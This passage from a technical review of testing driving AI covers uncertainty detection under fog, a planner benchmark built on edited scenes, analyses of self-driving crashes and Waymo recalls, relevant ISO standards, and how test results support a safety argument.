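|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 0.998 | 0.095 | 0.702 |
| A2D2, another German dataset | 0.999 | 0.370 | 0.185 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 0.999 | 0.295 | 0.449 |
| Cityscapes with rain | 0.991 | 0.446 | 0.497 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 0.845 | 0.502 | 0.660 |

An AUROC of 0.095 means that U3HS was nearly always less uncertain about an Indian street than about the kind of street it was trained on. This is comparable to misplaced confidence, but for whole images, although the test didn't count errors. Schmidt and colleagues explain that these uncertainty estimates suit small unknown objects and that averaging them over an image hides where they are high. The apparently excellent results of the density scores may partly reflect a change of camera, which would make the scores less useful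 for warning a driver about the road.

The added fog was the hardest to detect, so the team looked at three densities separately. As the fog setting rose from 0.005 to 0.02, the AUROC for detecting it rose from 0.678 to 0.985, while Prior2Former's segmentation score fell from 75.8 to 68.5 out of 100. The score is the overlap between predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that fog that is hard to detect also does little harm.

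Their own experiment with lost cargo casts doubt on this. They added the same fog to the Lost and Found images and measured the false-alarm rate, the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

| Fog setting | AUROC for detecting fog | False alarms, U3HS | False alarms, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.605 | 45.4% | 16.0% |
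| 0.01 | 0.703 | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.882 | 40.8% | 17.6% |

The lightest fog reduced U3HS's performance the most, and the detector was also worst at recognising it. Prior2Former's performance hardly changed. Whether light fog is harmless therefore depends on the network and the task, and a tester can't assume that a monitor for unfamiliar surroundings will warn whenever obstacle detection gets worse. The combined test is valuable because separate tests of fog and lost cargo would have missed this interaction.

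### Planners on edited scenes

ExceptionDrive tests planning rather than perception. Luo and colleagues took 850 real scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and used image-editing software to insert hazards such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. They defined 21 kinds of hazard and used a vision-language model to pick suitable scenes and check the edits. This left 3,181 pairs, each with a real scene and its edited copy. People checked 168 edited scenes and accepted 163.

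The path that the human driver originally took may run straight through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the correct answer. Instead, Luo and colleagues marked a region that the car must not enter and set a clearance $d_{\text{safe}}$ that it should keep. The unsafe rate is the share of edited scenes in which the planned path enters the region. Their main score also takes account of clearance:

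$$\text{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - u_i)\,\min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if the path enters the region and 0 if it doesn't, and $d_i$ is the smallest distance between the car and the region. If a planner's path enters the region in one of two scenes and passes at half the required clearance in the other, the planner's unsafe rate is 50% and its HCC is 25%.

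All seven planners did badly. The best, ST-P3, had an unsafe rate of 78.11% and an HCC of 21.03%, and the worst, DrivoR, had 92.13% and 4.86%. Dividing the HCC by the share of scenes without an intrusion gives a planner's average clearance when it stayed out of the region. This was 96% of the required distance for ST-P3 but only 57% for AutoVLA. Impromptu VLA changed its path most in response to the edits but still entered the region in 78.92% of the scenes.

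A robustness test counts a changed answer as a failure because the small perturbation doesn't change the true class. In ExceptionDrive, the edit changes what the car should do, so a model that ignores it has usually failed. The pairs look like those in a search for boundary cases, but they test whether the model responds to the edit.

The results don't show how often these planners would crash, because each planner predicted a path from recorded data and couldn't correct it as the car came closer. Many hazards also lie directly in the original path, so a planner that ignored every edit might score much like these seven. Counting how often the paths planned for the original scenes cross the hazard regions would give a baseline for measuring how much the hazards influenced the planners.

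The failures also cannot be attributed to perception, because a planner may have missed the hazard, misclassified it, or represented it correctly and still chosen a bad path. Another experiment suggests that recognition plays some part. Luo and colleagues had a vision-language model choose among five driving strategies, such as stopping or yielding. It was right 51.86% of the time from the images alone and 70.71% when another model first described the hazard. However, the description also recommended a strategy, so some of the gain may have come from that advice.

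### Accidents and recalls

Ouyang and colleagues motivate their work with two road accidents from 2016, although neither clearly resulted from a classification error. One was a fatal Tesla crash, and the other was a minor collision between a Google car and a bus.

In the Tesla crash, a car in Autopilot mode drove under a trailer that was crossing a highway in Florida. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the failure to the trailer's white colour against a bright sky and to its high ride height. This combination of two ordinary conditions fits BSI's meaning of "corner case" well. But the car did not detect the trailer at all, so there is no wrong class whose confidence one could examine. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that the system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, so better classification might not have prevented the crash.

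A Google self-driving car struck the side of a bus while trying to get around some sandbags in a wide lane. According to the company's report to California regulators, which Shepardson (2016) quotes in *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash*, the car and its test driver both predicted that the bus would slow down or let the car continue. That prediction was the error, and nothing in the report suggests that the car mistook the bus for something else.

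In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification among vehicle, bicycle and "other", and never settled on "pedestrian". After each change, it predicted the pedestrian's path without using the earlier positions. The system misclassified an unaltered scene, but whether it did so with high confidence can't be determined without the class probabilities. The repeated changes suggest low confidence, if anything. The crash also shows that an unstable label can lead to a serious failure when the planner discards earlier positions after each change, since those positions help predict an object's path whatever its label.

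Waymo's recalls in 2026 are harder to classify. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which robotaxis did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones. These were perception failures, but the filing doesn't specify whether the software missed the signs or misread them. In May, seven robotaxis near San Francisco drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to the filing, the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* mentions only the failure to recognise closures, which makes the cause sound more certain than it was.

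Waymo updated the software in June, but eight more incidents with closed lanes followed between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and stopped freeway trips until it had a lasting remedy. The later incidents may have had different causes from the earlier ones, but the June update evidently didn't work for every kind of closed lane. Testing a repair only on situations like those that exposed the fault carries this risk.

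The flood recall is the clearest case of a failure outside perception. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that an empty robotaxi detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed and drove on. Training a classifier on more flood images would not have corrected that response.

Investigators cannot assign any of these incidents with certainty to either kind of classifier failure. They would need the recorded images, the network's probabilities and a copy of the network to check the confidence and search for small changes to the images that alter the classification. Developers therefore need to keep all three for every software version on the road.

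### Standards and guidelines

Four sets of documents are relevant to a tester. They differ in how directly they deal with neural networks.

| Document | Edition | Main requirement or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Find and reduce hazards that arise without a technical fault, for example because a sensor or algorithm has limited performance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Manage the safety of AI in road vehicles from requirements and data to testing, the safety argument and monitoring in use |
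| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1, 2021; Part 2, 2023 | Assess the robustness of neural networks; Part 1 is an overview and Part 2 covers formal methods |
| AIST guideline | 4th Japanese edition, 2023; 3rd English edition, 2023 | Set quality goals for products that use machine learning and pursue them through development and evaluation |

ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, and they have to look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable too. This search includes confident outliers, because an unfamiliar sign that the classifier misreads is an unknown hazard until somebody finds it. For boundary cases, ISO 21448 covers small natural changes that can trigger a hazard, such as a slight blur,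 but deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. A company that assigns the two standards to separate teams should make sure that one of them tests altered signs.

ISO/PAS 8800 connects this work to the development of the AI component. Its coverage of data is especially relevant to confident errors, because a team must specify which conditions the data should cover before it can notice that some are missing. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

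The ISO/IEC 24029 series applies most closely to boundary cases. A formal method can prove that a network's answer stays the same throughout a stated set of inputs, such as all images within ε of an original. Like the certificates for smoothed classifiers, the proof covers only the stated set. It also does not show that the original answer was right, so a network can be provably stable around an input it misclassifies.

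AIST, the institute where Ouyang and colleagues developed their definition, publishes the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*. The fourth Japanese edition appeared in December 2023, and the latest published English version is the third edition, from January of that year. The guideline treats a trained model's correctness on its datasets and its stability on other inputs as separate qualities. This is closer to a two-part test than to the single set in Ouyang and colleagues' formula, but the division is different. A confident error on an unfamiliar sign would count as a lack of stability, even if no small perturbation changes the answer.

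These documents leave developers to choose and justify ε, the confidence threshold and the acceptable error rate for a particular vehicle, so developers who follow one of them still need to report those numbers.

### Claims in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Tests with inputs near the decision boundary and tests with inputs misclassified with high confidence can both supply evidence, but the claims they support have different limits.

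A test of boundary cases might support the claim that, for 81% of 2,000 test signs, the classifier was right and AutoAttack found no L-infinity perturbation of up to 2/255 that caused an error. This claim is limited to those signs, that norm, that perturbation limit and that attack, so it doesn't extend to signs with stickers on them or signs covered in snow.

A test report might state that a classifier made no errors with a confidence above 0.95 on a random sample of 3,000 signs on Bavarian roads, in daylight between April and September. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such errors is then below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% statistical confidence. This bound applies to the operating domain from which the sample came, meaning the roads and conditions in which the system is allowed to drive. Extending the service to winter or to Austria requires a new sample.

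Even a good bound on the error rate can allow many errors. If 1,000 cars each pass 100 signs a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 amounts to 100 confident misreadings daily. The safety argument must then include evidence about what happens after a misreading, such as whether a map contradicts the wrong speed limit or the planner slows the car anyway. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is valid only if they fail independently, and they may not, because heavy snow can cover a sign and block a lidar at the same time.

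| Test | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the classifier | A minimum number of boundary cases for a stated norm and ε | Whether a stronger attack would find more |
| Formal proof or certificate | No change of answer within a stated set of inputs | Whether the original answer is right |
| Altered signs on a test track | How often those signs affect those cars | Other patterns, cars and speeds |
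| Random sample from the operating domain | An upper bound on the rate of confident errors | Rare conditions and other domains |
| Road-anomaly dataset | Whether the software notices certain unfamiliar objects | How common such objects are |
| Edited scenes for a planner | Whether planned paths avoid certain hazards | Whether the car would correct its path in time |
| Accident or recall report | Proof that a failure can happen | Its frequency and often its cause |

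The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. Waymo began its June update on June 16 and had installed it on every driverless vehicle by June 29. A robustness test can be repeated for each version because it can run overnight on stored images. Repeating the random-sample test is harder, because once engineers have trained on the errors from one sample, they need newly labelled photographs to test the next version.
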